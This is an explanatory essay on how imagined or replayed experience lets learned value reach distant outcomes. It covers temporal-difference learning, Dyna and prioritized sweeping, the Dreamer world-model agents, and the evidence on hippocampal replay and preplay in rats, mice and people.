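# How imagined experience lets learned value reach distant outcomes

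## What learned value is and why distant outcomes are hard for it to reach

Learned value is an animal's, person's or program's estimate, based on experience, of how much reward will follow a situation or an action. The concept comes from the psychology of conditioning and from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn what to do from reward. It easily explains why a rat hurries to a lever that has delivered food a few dozen times. It is harder to explain why a nineteen-year-old student feels drawn to becoming a vet. She has never worked in a veterinary practice, so the job has never rewarded her, yet the prospect already affects which courses she takes and which cities she looks at. To explain her feeling in terms of learned value, we need to know where the information behind it came from.

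Some of this value may have come from ordinary learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes second-order conditioning, in which an animal that already responds to a cue predicting food can come to respond the same way to another cue that appears with it. If the student's parents brightened whenever vets came up, the word could have gained value from their approval rather than from the work itself. A more ambitious explanation is that the brain also uses what it has learned about how the world works to simulate outcomes it has never reached, and adjusts its values partly as if the simulated events had happened.

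### Reward, value and error

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) liken reward to pleasure and pain and treat value as a prediction of reward. Without reward there would be nothing to predict, but the agent chooses by value. In an animal, value learning begins from an *innate reward signal*, a response that needs no learning, such as a newborn's pleasure at a drop of sugar water. *Value* is learned. The sound of the fridge door has value for a cat because the cat has learned that food tends to come next.

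A *prediction error* is the difference between what the agent gets (the reward, plus the value of what follows) and the value it expected. A traveller who expects a dull layover and meets an old friend at the gate has a positive prediction error. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. A learning algorithm multiplies value by γ for each further step into the future, so with γ = 0.9, a biscuit two steps away counts for 0.81 of a biscuit now. A *world model* is learned knowledge of what follows from what, which an agent can run forward or backward to produce simulated experience. A driver who knows her town can work out at home how she would get around a closed bridge. Animals can acquire this knowledge without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa cite work by Tolman and others in which associations that animals learned during free exploration later guided their behaviour.

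Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, give the usual formal definition. The value of taking an action in a state is the expected size of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on, provided the agent carries on behaving in its usual way. Everything after R₁ in that sum is just γ times the value of the next state. An agent therefore doesn't have to wait for the whole future to unfold before it learns something. It can take one step, look at the reward and at its own estimate for the place where it has landed, and correct the estimate for the place it has left:

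V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of their values, r is the reward for the move, and γ is the discount factor. The arrow means that the right side replaces the old V(s). The bracket is the prediction error, and the step size α is the fraction of that error the agent corrects in one update. Suppose V(s) is 0.5, the move brings no reward, V(s′) is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so V(s) rises by a tenth of that, to 0.54. Correcting one estimate with another is efficient, but it also passes errors in V(s′) on to V(s).

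There is decent evidence that brains do something like this. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one. The same neurons fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not respond to a fully expected reward. The bracket in the formula follows the same pattern. Steinberg and colleagues later tested in rats whether dopamine activity causes learning. If an animal already has one reliable cue for food, it normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because the food is no surprise. Artificially stimulating dopamine neurons made the rats learn about the second cue anyway.

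The match is only partial. In their review of these experiments, Dudhabhate and Costa point out that many dopamine neurons do not behave like prediction errors, and that dopamine also takes part in learning where there is no reward to predict. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) still described the mechanism as unknown before looking for the algorithm's steps in the wiring between dopamine neurons and their targets. Dudhabhate and Costa also find that the original model assumes stored value changes only through changes in value that the animal experiences directly. If that were strictly true of people, nothing the student imagined could alter her stored value of being a vet.

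### Ten walks down a corridor

Value spreads slowly even when an agent reaches the reward. Suppose an agent walks through a corridor of ten states, numbered from the entrance, starting in state 1. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving state 10, and every other move gives 0. Every value starts at 0, γ = 0.9, and α = 1, so each update corrects the whole error.

On its first walk, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2. It receives no reward, and state 2 has a value of 0, so the error is 0 and V(1) doesn't change. The same happens at every state until the last. On leaving state 10, the agent receives 1 where it expected 0, and V(10) becomes 1. V(9) is still 0 because it was updated before V(10) rose. On the second walk, V(9) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but V(8) stays at 0 until the third.

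| Walk | State that gains value | New value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.39 |

The entrance, state 1, first acquires value on the tenth walk, when its value becomes 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. Until then, an agent there has no more reason to enter this corridor than an empty one. This result assumes α = 1, which is a favorable setting. With α = 0.1, a more usual setting in a world with some noise, state 1 still first gains value on the tenth walk, but only about 0.00000000004.

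The same thing happens in less contrived settings. Sutton and Barto describe a program in a maze of 47 squares with a reward only at the goal. When the program learned only from its real moves, each run taught it one more step of the route, working back from the goal. It needed about 25 runs to get close to the best path, even though Sutton and Barto had tuned its settings for that way of learning.

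They also concede that the comparison is a little unfair, because the slowness comes from the one-step update. A learner can instead remember the whole walk and, when the reward arrives, credit every state it passed through. In the corridor, with α = 1, one walk would then give all ten states their correct values. Learning from real experience therefore doesn't always have to carry value back one state at a time, but every version of the update still requires someone to have walked down the corridor and got the reward.

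### Steps, years and unfamiliarity

"Distant" can mean several things, and the corridor shows only one of them, distance in steps. An outcome is distant in this sense when many states lie between it and the present, as checkmate is at the start of a half-hour chess game. Repetition overcomes this kind of distance, since value spreads back to the start after enough games or enough walks down the corridor.

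Distance in time is different, because even a single act can come long before its reward. After someone signs a pension form, thirty years may pass before the money comes. If γ is 0.9 per year, a reward of 1 after thirty years is worth about 0.04 today. That is the correct value by the agent's own standard, so more practice would not raise it. The algorithm takes γ as given, whether or not a person ought to discount so steeply. Long delays also make practice scarce. If each crossing of the corridor took ten years, the ten walks in the table would take a century, and a person can't live through ten careers to learn how the first year of one should feel.

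Unfamiliarity, the distance between an outcome and anything the agent has lived through, is another difficulty. Suppose the corridor has a side door and the agent always walks past it. After a thousand walks the estimates for the ten states are perfect, but the estimate for the room behind the door is still its starting value of 0, which carries no information. More walks won't change it unless one goes through the door. In Sutton and Barto's example, a program that learns noughts and crosses starts every unfinished position at 0.5, as a guess that the chances are even, and a position that never comes up keeps that value. Aminmansour and colleagues call the values of states that an agent cannot reach "arbitrary", and those of states it rarely visits "undertrained".

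A person facing a new situation can borrow value from similar situations. The student has nursed a sick dog and liked it, which may explain a good part of her feeling, again without any simulation. But borrowing works only to the extent that the situations are alike, and an afternoon with her own dog resembles a career in veterinary medicine in few of the ways that matter. It leaves out the night calls, the owners who cannot pay, and putting healthy animals down.

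A world model could in principle do better, because it can combine familiar experiences in ways that have never occurred. Someone considering becoming a vet knows what it is like to be woken at three in the morning and how a frightened animal behaves, so she can imagine the two together and notice how she feels about it. Becoming a vet is distant from her in every sense: it requires years of training and dozens of intermediate steps, and it leads to a daily life she has never experienced. She most needs something other than more practice to deal with that unfamiliarity.

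### Simulating, scoring and storing

The proposal that imagination trains value combines three separate claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for all. The first is that the brain simulates sequences of states it has not experienced. The second is that it evaluates these simulated states as good or bad. The third is that this evaluation changes the value the brain stores, so that the person later treats the option differently even when she isn't imagining it.

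Each claim can be true without the next. A person can picture an unfamiliar street in detail and feel nothing about it, in which case they have simulated it without scoring it. Brain activity that looks like rehearsal may also serve another purpose. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, studied replay, the rapid reactivation of past experience in sequence, in human volunteers. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning would help more. After the volunteers had learned the result, with no decision pending, replay favoured the paths they had visited less often recently, which the researchers interpreted as a way of preserving memories. Neither pattern requires a lasting change in value, and because the replay was of prior experience, the study doesn't settle the claim about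 simulation either.

Mattar and Daw explicitly defend the storage claim. According to *Exploring replay*, they proposed that each replay event is a value update, in which information from a model of the world changes the stored value of one action in one state. This would be an *offline update*, a change to stored value that comes from remembered or simulated experience rather than from a current event.

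The main alternative is *decision-time simulation*, in which the agent runs its world model to choose its next action. Sutton and Barto call the two uses of a model background planning and decision-time planning, and note that the agent typically discards the values it computes during decision-time planning. A conventional chess program, for example, searches ahead from the current position, applies a fixed scoring rule to the positions at the end of the search, carries the scores back to the current position, picks a move and discards the scores. Playing the game doesn't change the scoring rule, but the program still plays far better than it would without the search. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says a key advantage of such planning is that behaviour can adapt quickly when the model is accurate.

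The student could be doing the same. On the evening before the application deadline, she imagines a week as a vet and a week as an accountant, likes the first better, and applies to veterinary school. Imagination has determined her choice even if the scores are lost a minute later. Her stored values may then change too, but through the ordinary route of real rewards and disappointments at veterinary school. So an experiment in which people imagine something and then choose differently provides good evidence that they simulate and score outcomes, but little evidence about whether they store the scores. The same is true of hippocampal activity that precedes a good decision. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* suggests that forward replays could be a core component of planning, and they could play that role whether or not any value remained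 after the choice.

A brain has practical reasons both to update stored value through simulation and to use simulation only for the choice at hand. Stored value is quick to use, which matters when there is no time to think. But a bad simulation can keep misleading the agent if it changes stored value instead of informing only one choice. Van Hasselt and colleagues, whose work Aminmansour and colleagues discuss, therefore suggested that programs should use forward simulation only at decision time. An agent can also combine the two approaches. Sutton and Barto treat how long an agent keeps its updated values as a design choice, ranging from permanent storage to immediate disposal.

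One way to tell whether a value is stored or simulated at decision time is to measure it after the imagining has stopped, in conditions where the person cannot imagine the outcome again. Another is to change a fact. Suppose the student learns that vets in her country now work every weekend. If her preference depends on a fresh simulation each time, it should change as soon as the new fact enters her world model. A stored value would stay the same until a real or imagined experience updated it, so she might still feel drawn to a job that she no longer thinks she would like.

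## How an agent learns value from simulated experience

In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a design for a program that learns partly from steps it never takes. He called it Dyna. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, applied one learning rule both to real steps and to hypothetical steps that the program generates from its own world model. The version called Dyna-Q runs in a loop:

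1. The agent notes its current state, s, and carries out an action, a. It receives a reward, r, and arrives in a new state, s′.
2. It updates its stored value for taking a in s.
3. It records the step in its world model: in s, action a brought r and led to s′.
4. It picks at random a state it has been in before, and an action it has taken there. It doesn't move.
5. It looks up in the world model which reward and which next state follow.
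6. It applies the update from line 2 to this simulated step.

The agent repeats lines 4 to 6 a fixed number of times and then acts again. The update in lines 2 and 6 is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the next state. If each state offers only one action, as in the corridor, this is the same rule as before with Q written for V. Line 6 is an offline update in its plainest form. It changes the same stored number that line 2 changes, and the agent keeps no record of how much of that number came from real steps.

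### One walk instead of ten

In the ten-state corridor from earlier, with γ = 0.9, α = 1 and a reward of 1 on leaving state 10, the first real walk sets V(10) to 1 and leaves the other nine values at 0. The world model now contains all ten steps, so the agent can stop walking and simulate them, starting near the end and working backward. The first simulated update sets V(9) to 0.9, the second sets V(8) to 0.81, and the ninth sets V(1), the value of the entrance, to 0.39. Without simulation, the agent needed ten real walks for V(1) to reach that value.

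With α = 0.1, the same nine updates give state 1 almost no value, just as ten real walks did. However, the agent can keep simulating without taking another real step. The model also contains the rewarded step out of state 10, so repeated sweeps raise V(10) towards 1, and the values of the earlier states rise in turn. About two hundred backward sweeps over the ten states bring V(1) to within one per cent of 0.39. This would be riskier in a noisy world, because the agent would be learning two hundred times from a single walk that may have been unrepresentative.

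Sutton tried an early version of Dyna in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with 0, 10 or 100 simulated steps for each real one. With 100, the program had generally found the best path by its fourth trip. On the first trip, it learned only the last step before the goal, as it did without simulation. Halfway through the second trip, the program without simulation had still learned only that step, while the one with 100 simulated steps had learned good moves for much of the maze.

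### Which step to simulate next

Much of the speed in the corridor came from the backward order. Dyna draws its remembered states at random, and most draws change no values. Just after the first walk, only a draw of state 9 changes anything. After that only state 8 does, then state 7, and so on down to state 1. Drawing each needed state takes ten tries on average, so V(1) reaches 0.39 after about 90 simulated updates. The chance that nine random draws come in exactly the right order is one in a billion. Repeatedly working forward from the entrance takes 81 updates, which is hardly better than random draws.

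In a less orderly environment, an agent may not know where the end is, so it can't be told to start there. In the early 1990s, Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson found a general rule that produces the right order, which they called prioritized sweeping. Peng and Williams were working on a very similar one. In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moore and Atkeson's agent keeps a list of each state's known predecessors, the states from which it has stepped there. Whenever a state's value changes, its predecessors go into a queue, each with a priority equal to the size of the change multiplied by the probability of stepping from that predecessor into the changed state. The agent updates the state at the front of the queue, adds that state's predecessors, and repeats this until the queue is empty or it runs out of time.

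In the corridor, the first real reward changes V(10) by 1, which puts state 9 in the queue. Updating state 9 changes its value by 0.9, which puts state 8 in the queue. The agent makes exactly nine useful updates and stops at the entrance, which has no predecessor. The queue produces this backward order without a separate rule for it. When a real step matches the agent's predictions, the agent uses its computing time to update states still in the queue, which may be in another part of the maze.

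Moore and Atkeson compared prioritized sweeping with Dyna on mazes of several sizes, letting each program process ten states per real step. They gave Dyna their own exploration method so that differences in exploration would not decide the result. In a maze of 4,528 states, Dyna needed 245,000 real steps before 98 per cent of its later decisions were the best available, while prioritized sweeping needed 59,000. In a small maze of 117 states, prioritized sweeping had no advantage. The gap also narrowed when they made half of all moves in the large maze go astray at random, with Dyna needing 310,000 steps and prioritized sweeping 200,000.

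Another of Moore and Atkeson's tests suggests that much of the gain is in computing time. The program had to find the shortest way to move and turn a rod through a maze. With 100 updates per real step, Dyna needed 55,000 real steps and prioritized sweeping needed 14,000. With 2,000 updates per real step, Dyna needed only 21,000 real steps, though it took almost twice as long to compute. Prioritized sweeping barely improved, to 13,500, because it had already learned nearly all it could from its experience. So a lot of simulation can partly make up for updating in a bad order. Order matters more for a brain with limited time, and Mattar and Daw later asked which memories it should replay first.

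### A route the agent has never taken

So far, simulation has only sped up learning about a corridor the agent has already walked. A second corridor has five states, A to E. On another day, someone puts the agent in A. It walks to E, finds no reward, and comes to a closed glass door. Through the glass it can see the entrance to the first corridor. Then someone carries the agent away.

The agent has never gone through that door, but its world model can include the step: from E, through the door, to state 1, with no reward on the way. A simulated update gives E a value of 0.9 × 0.39 = 0.35. Four more carry value back along the new corridor:

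| State | Value before simulation | Value after simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0 | 0.35 |
| D | 0 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.28 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 |
| A | 0 | 0.23 |

If someone puts the agent in A the next morning, with the glass door on one side and an empty passage on the other, it will head for the glass door. It will do this even though it has never walked from A to the reward and no step it took in the second corridor led to a reward.

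This required a correct join and an estimate of the reward at the far end. If the glass is really a mirror with a broom cupboard behind it, the five states get exactly the same values, and all five are wrong. The reward estimate is necessary because the updates only pass value from one state to another. Here the agent had collected the reward itself. If someone had removed the agent just before it left state 10, and nothing had suggested a reward there, every value would have stayed at 0 however many times it simulated all fifteen steps.

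A student who wants to be a vet can probably work out a route to the job from what she already knows. She has sat exams, she has a cousin at university, and she has watched a vet treat her dog. Estimating how rewarding the job would be is harder for her, because she has never been a vet.

Dyna alone doesn't discover untried routes. In Sutton's experiments with Dyna-Q, the model initially assumed that any untried action would bring no reward and leave the agent where it was, so an untried door was equivalent to a wall. To get the program to test such assumptions, Sutton added a bonus to the reward for each action, which grew with the square root of the time since the program had last tried it in the actual maze. Simulated updates spread this bonus through the maze like any other reward, so the program could head for a neglected action from several rooms away. When Sutton opened a shortcut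 after 3,000 steps, only the program with the bonus found it. Before then, that program had collected reward at a slightly lower rate because it kept checking things that hadn't changed. The bonus encourages the program to try an unfamiliar option but doesn't estimate how good that option is.

### Replaying, generating and looking ahead

The agent would not have needed a world model for the second corridor if the door had been open and it had taken one step through before someone carried the agent away. Its memory would then contain every step from A to the reward, in two separate batches, and rerunning the update on those memories would be enough to connect them. This is called experience replay. The original Dyna-Q does little more when the world is small and predictable. It picks a remembered state and action, and the model returns what happened last time.

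If the door stays shut, the agent needs a model that can *generate* steps. Stored memories contain no step from E to state 1, so replay alone leaves E at 0 forever. A model also lets the agent work backward from states where something important has just changed, which two papers cited by Aminmansour and colleagues count among the main benefits of having one. But a model can generate steps that are false from the start, whereas faithfully stored steps become wrong only if they go out of date.

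Decision-time simulation could also lead the agent from A to the reward, but the agent would have to simulate fifteen steps every time it came back to A. If each state offered two choices, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sequences to consider. Dyna avoids this by looking only one step ahead at a time and storing the result, so that the next one-step look starts from a better estimate. Sutton argued that a long series of these shallow searches eventually gives the same answer as a search of any depth. The agent can then act by looking up the best action, with no planning between perception and action, as Sutton explained in his 1991 summary, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*.

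### Agents trained in imagination

Modern programs use the same idea in worlds far too large for a table of states. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which consists of three neural networks. The world model compresses what the agent observes, such as the image on a screen, into a code and predicts the code that will follow each action. The critic estimates value, and the actor chooses actions. Researchers call the training "imagination", meaning that the world model runs on its own predictions with no input from the game.

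Each imagined stretch begins at a moment the agent has really experienced. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts what follows, and this continues to a horizon of 16 steps. The game pays out nothing during these steps. A reward predictor, which the agent has trained on the rewards it received in real play, supplies them instead. At the horizon, the critic's estimate stands in for everything that would come later. In its simplest form, the value that an imagined stretch of n steps suggests for its first state is

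r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

where r₁ to rₙ are the predicted rewards and v is the critic's value for the state where the stretch stops. (DreamerV3 actually blends sums of this kind over different lengths.) The critic then learns to predict the result. This is the corridor update with a longer stride, since each stretch carries value back by up to 16 states instead of one.

A state's estimated value depends heavily on the last term, v. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so this term keeps about 95 per cent of its weight after 16 steps. If rewards arrived at an even rate, the imagined steps would account for less than a twentieth of the state's value. In the video game *Minecraft*, which the agent plays at 20 steps a second, 16 steps last 0.8 seconds. The agent imagines many of these short moments rather than a whole expedition, and the critic links them together.

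DreamerV3's best-known success was also in *Minecraft*. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron, smelt it and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of the agent from scratch, with no human examples. All ten found diamonds within 100 million steps, while the other algorithms they tested got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. The researchers did make the game easier by making blocks break much faster, because breaking a block normally means holding a button down for hundreds of steps, which an agent acting at random would practically never do.

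The agent got a reward of 1 for each of twelve items, from the first log to the diamond. Each item was close enough to the one before it for its reward to affect what the agent did at that earlier stage. The diamond's reward could not have guided the agent directly from 20 minutes away. With γ = 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds, counts for only 5 per cent of its size, and one 20 minutes away counts for nothing measurable.

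The comparison also doesn't show how much of DreamerV3's success came from imagination. The rival algorithms differed from it in other ways, and Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depended mostly on training the world model to reconstruct its inputs. That training could help an agent simply by giving it a better description of where it is. DreamerV3's values also don't come purely from simulation, because its critic learns from stored real experience too, at a lower weight.

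*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles of stored and imagined experience more sharply. Its agent, an extension of DreamerV3, trains its world model on stored experience and its actor and critic entirely on imagined experience, so replay affects learned value only through the model. The agent divides its memory between recent experience and a random sample of all its past experience. When it learned six unrelated Atari games one after another, it forgot the earlier ones much less than DreamerV3 did with the same amount of memory.

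Dreamer 4, an agent that learned *Minecraft* without playing it, provides a cleaner test of imagination. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first learned to predict the recordings, then to copy the players and to predict reward from events marked in the recordings. Finally, it practised inside its own world model, again using a value estimate to account for rewards beyond the imagined stretch. Tests before and after this last stage showed that the practice raised success rates beyond copying alone, especially for harder items, and that the agent reached the items sooner.

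In 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, the finished agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time. It got a diamond in 0.7 per cent of games, or about seven. That rate is low, but the agent took no steps in the real game while it was learning. It did have help from a fixed series of prompts that specified which item to pursue next, and its reward estimates were ultimately based on people playing the real game.

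## What the hippocampus replays, and what it plays before an experience

Researchers can look at the steps a program such as Dreamer 4 imagines, but in an animal they have to infer simulated steps from the firing of neurons. Most of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory for places and events. In rats and mice it contains *place cells*, neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in one area, called the cell's *place field*. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in the order in which it reaches their fields.

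Place cells also fire when the rat is asleep or resting quietly. During these periods, the hippocampus produces *sharp-wave ripples*, brief bursts in which many neurons fire together and the local electrical signal oscillates very fast. Within a ripple, place cells often fire in an order that matches a path. Researchers call this *replay* if the path runs through an environment the animal knows, and *preplay* if the animal has not yet taken the path. Both terms describe a match between two orders of firing, without implying that the animal is remembering or imagining anything.

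### Reading a path from a burst of firing

The simplest method compares the order in which place cells fire during rest with the order of their fields on the track. For example, five cells, A to E, might have fields in that order along a track. If they fire in the order A, B, C, D, E within a tenth of a second while the rat rests, the correlation between the two orders is 1. The order E, D, C, B, A gives −1 and counts as the same path in reverse. But five cells can fire in 120 different orders, so a perfect match in either direction will happen by chance about once in 60 bursts. With four cells, it will happen about once in 12. An hour of rest can contain hundreds of bursts, so chance alone could produce a few perfect matches.

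Researchers therefore repeat the analysis a hundred times or more on shuffled data, randomly swapping the cells' identities each time so that cell C's spikes might count as cell A's. A burst counts as a match if its correlation, positive or negative, is more extreme than about 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. Roughly one burst in twenty will still pass by chance, so researchers check whether a larger share of real bursts than of shuffled ones passes.

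Another method, Bayesian decoding, uses every spike instead of just the first from each cell. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, give the formula:

P(x | spikes) ∝ α₁(x)^k₁ × α₂(x)^k₂ × … × exp(−T[α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …])

Here x is a position on the track, T is the length of a short time window, and k₁ is the number of spikes from cell 1 in that window. Researchers measure α₁(x), cell 1's average firing rate at x, while the animal runs. The sign ∝ means the right side gives the relative probability of each position.

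Suppose three cells have fields at the left, middle and right of a track, and each fires 20 times a second inside its field and once a second outside it. The exponential is then the same at every position and cancels. If only the middle cell fires in a window, and it fires once, the left, middle and right score 1, 20 and 1, so the probability that the firing represents the middle is 20/22, or 91 per cent. If the window before decodes to the left and the window after decodes to the right, the burst traces a path along the track. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues used windows of 5 milliseconds and fitted a straight line through the decoded positions. They kept a burst if its line fitted better than 95 per cent of the lines from 1,000 shuffles.

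A decoder can only return positions on the track it was built for. Even if a burst represents last week's cage, the decoder will return the closest match on the track. No firing rates exist for places the rat has never visited, so researchers testing for preplay have to let the rat in later, measure the rates then, and use them to interpret firing from the earlier rest.

*Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns* describes a way to look for sequences without place fields. The method fits a hidden Markov model to the bursts alone. The model infers a set of recurring states and the probability of moving from one to another. The bursts took up 1.8 per cent of the animals' time on the track, whereas ordinary decoding relied on the 34.8 per cent they spent running. Researchers could use the method to detect an order in the firing before they know which place it corresponds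 to, but to identify the place they would still need to compare the sequence with firing there.

### Replay in sleep, in reverse and on the way to a goal

In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together in the sleep that followed. Comparing cells in pairs can't show the order of a whole path, but Lee and Wilson later found longer firing sequences in slow-wave sleep.

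In 2006 David Foster and Wilson reported that after a rat had run to the end of a track and stopped, its place cells fired in reverse order, from the end of the track back towards the start. In the ten-state corridor, updating states in this order carries the reward's value to the entrance in nine updates. Reward also affects how often reverse replay occurs, which adds to the suspicion that the replay helps the animal learn value.

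But a backward order could also arise from how neurons are connected. In *Forward and reverse delay-driven hippocampal replay without symmetric plasticity*, Reich, Cook and colleagues (2026) simulated a ring of neurons that excite one another after a short delay. Once the ring had learned a pattern of activity travelling in one direction, it repeated the pattern at about twice the original speed when the input stopped. After about 10 milliseconds of input in the opposite direction, it ran the pattern backward at about three times the original speed. The model has no reward and doesn't learn value. Reverse replay may still help with learning value, but its direction alone is weak evidence that it evolved for that purpose.

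Replay in animals is much faster than the original experience. Dragoi (2013), in *Internal operations in the hippocampus*, says that while an animal is exploring, its place cells already run through short stretches of a path 8 to 16 times faster than the animal does. Ripples compress paths by a similar or slightly larger factor. Reich and colleagues cite a factor of up to 20, which would compress a ten-second run into half a second. One trip along a new track is enough for replay to appear.

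Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, asked whether these sequences are related to where an animal goes next. They put rats in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. A rat first had to search for liquid chocolate in a well it couldn't predict. The next chocolate was always in a "home" well, which changed each day, and then the rat had to search again. They recorded up to 250 neurons at a time from four rats and decoded the bursts that occurred while a rat stood still.

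They found 2,028 bursts that traced a smooth path, lasting 104 milliseconds on average. The paths covered between 40 and 199 centimetres, which would take a rat 0.8 to 4 seconds at 50 centimetres a second. When the rat was away from home, the paths were more likely to end at the home well than anywhere else in the arena. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the paths matched that route too, and their representation of the home well was weaker. The paths did not similarly emphasize the well where the rat had last found an unpredictable reward, so the rats were not simply replaying the last place where they had eaten.

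This is good evidence that the sequences are about the future, but weaker evidence that they help the rat choose, since a rat that had already decided to go home might produce the same firing before acting on that decision.

### Routes made from familiar pieces

During the first 19 trials of each day in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, the search well was different every time, so every trip home was a new combination of start and destination. The decoded paths still matched the route the rat was about to take, which means the hippocampus had represented a journey the rat had not made before, though across a familiar floor.

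Gupta and colleagues reported in 2010 that rats' replay sometimes followed shortcuts through a maze that they had never run. Azizi, Wiskott and Cheng (2013), in *A computational model for preplay in the hippocampus*, list this among the results that a simple recording of experience cannot explain. Pfeiffer and Foster had left open whether replay could also adjust to obstacles. In 2022 Widloski and Foster moved the barriers in an arena and found that replayed paths went around them in their new positions, although the place fields had not generally rearranged. The rats moved among the barriers during the experiment, so part of these routes could have come from recent experience.

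There is evidence of reordering in people too. Liu and colleagues (2019) taught volunteers a rule for ordering pictures, then showed them pictures in a scrambled sequence. During rest, the volunteers' brain activity followed the order implied by the rule rather than the order they had seen. The researchers recorded from outside the head and couldn't see individual place cells, so the comparison with rats is indirect, but the result extends the idea of reordering beyond routes through space.

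In each case the brain rearranges pieces of past experience. Rearrangement would be enough to join the two corridors on either side of the glass door, but simulating a room the agent had never entered would be harder.

The brain also doesn't need to search for something useful to produce a new route. In *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026) trained artificial neural networks to track position from movement, then let them run on internal noise alone. The networks generated sequences that resembled the paths in their training. When the researchers added adaptation, a form of negative feedback on recently active neurons, the sequences covered more of the learned space but slowed down. Adding a form of momentum made them both fast and exploratory. A rat's new shortcut could likewise result from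 noise in a well-trained world model. The shortcut could still be useful for learning, since Dyna also randomly picks which steps to simulate.

### Matches that exist before the first visit

Place fields in a new environment seem unrelated to those in an old one. Two cells with neighbouring fields on one track may have fields at opposite ends of another. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (Breffle, Germaine and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which rats' hippocampal maps remained uncorrelated across as many as 11 environments. Researchers therefore usually assumed that the order in which cells fire in a new environment first arises during the first visit.

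Dragoi and Tonegawa challenged this in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies* (2010). They recorded from mice that were running and resting on a familiar track, then removed a barrier and let them onto a new arm. They then went back to the earlier rest periods and examined bursts in which at least four of the new arm's place cells had fired. In 14.2 per cent of these bursts, the firing order matched the cells' later order on the arm, compared with 3.2 per cent expected by chance. Of 75 matching bursts, 54 had no significant correlation with the familiar track, so they are hard to dismiss as ordinary replay.

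In another experiment, four mice that had never been on a linear track rested in a high-walled box from which they couldn't see one. In 16.1 per cent of their bursts, the order in which cells fired matched the order when the mice first ran on the track. This result is stranger than the first because these mice had no information about the track, whereas a mouse resting near a barrier might know something about the space beyond it. If their hippocampus produced the sequence in advance, it can't have done so by simulating the track.

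In 2015 Foster's laboratory reported that it could not find the effect. The group recorded hundreds of place cells while rats explored three new tracks. The cells produced many bursts before the first run, but their firing order matched the later order on the tracks no better than shuffled data did. To check whether the large number of cells explained this result, the researchers reduced the recordings to 15 cells. The 8,310 bursts analyzed this way had a median correlation of 0.35, against 0.36 for the shuffled data. Bursts that traced paths appeared only after the experience. Giving the rats a drug during the experience that blocks NMDA receptors, which are important for changing the strength of connections between neurons, prevented these bursts from forming.

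Supporters of preplay have since reported it in two independent datasets and argued that statistical oversights could hide it. Dragoi and Tonegawa had already suggested that some earlier studies missed it because they compared only pairs of cells, and that others had too little data. A lack of data doesn't explain the 2015 result well, because that experiment included many cells and bursts.

Positive results can also look stronger than they are, because repeated bursts of activity may not be independent evidence. Suppose a hippocampus had only one habitual sequence of five cells and produced it 200 times in a night. The next day's track has a one-in-60 chance of giving the cells a matching order, forward or backward. If it does, all 200 bursts will match. A test that treats the bursts as independent will then put the odds against luck at billions to one, even though the probability of all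 200 matching was one in 60.

Azizi and colleagues found a similar result when they simulated a hippocampal network containing several maps. They compared the network's spontaneous sequences with a new map whose place fields they had scattered at random. Some sequences were still significantly correlated with the new map, because its order happened to resemble that of an old one. Such coincidences can't easily explain Dragoi and Tonegawa's second experiment, in which all four mice showed the effect. But the number of mice is a better measure of the independent evidence than the number of bursts.

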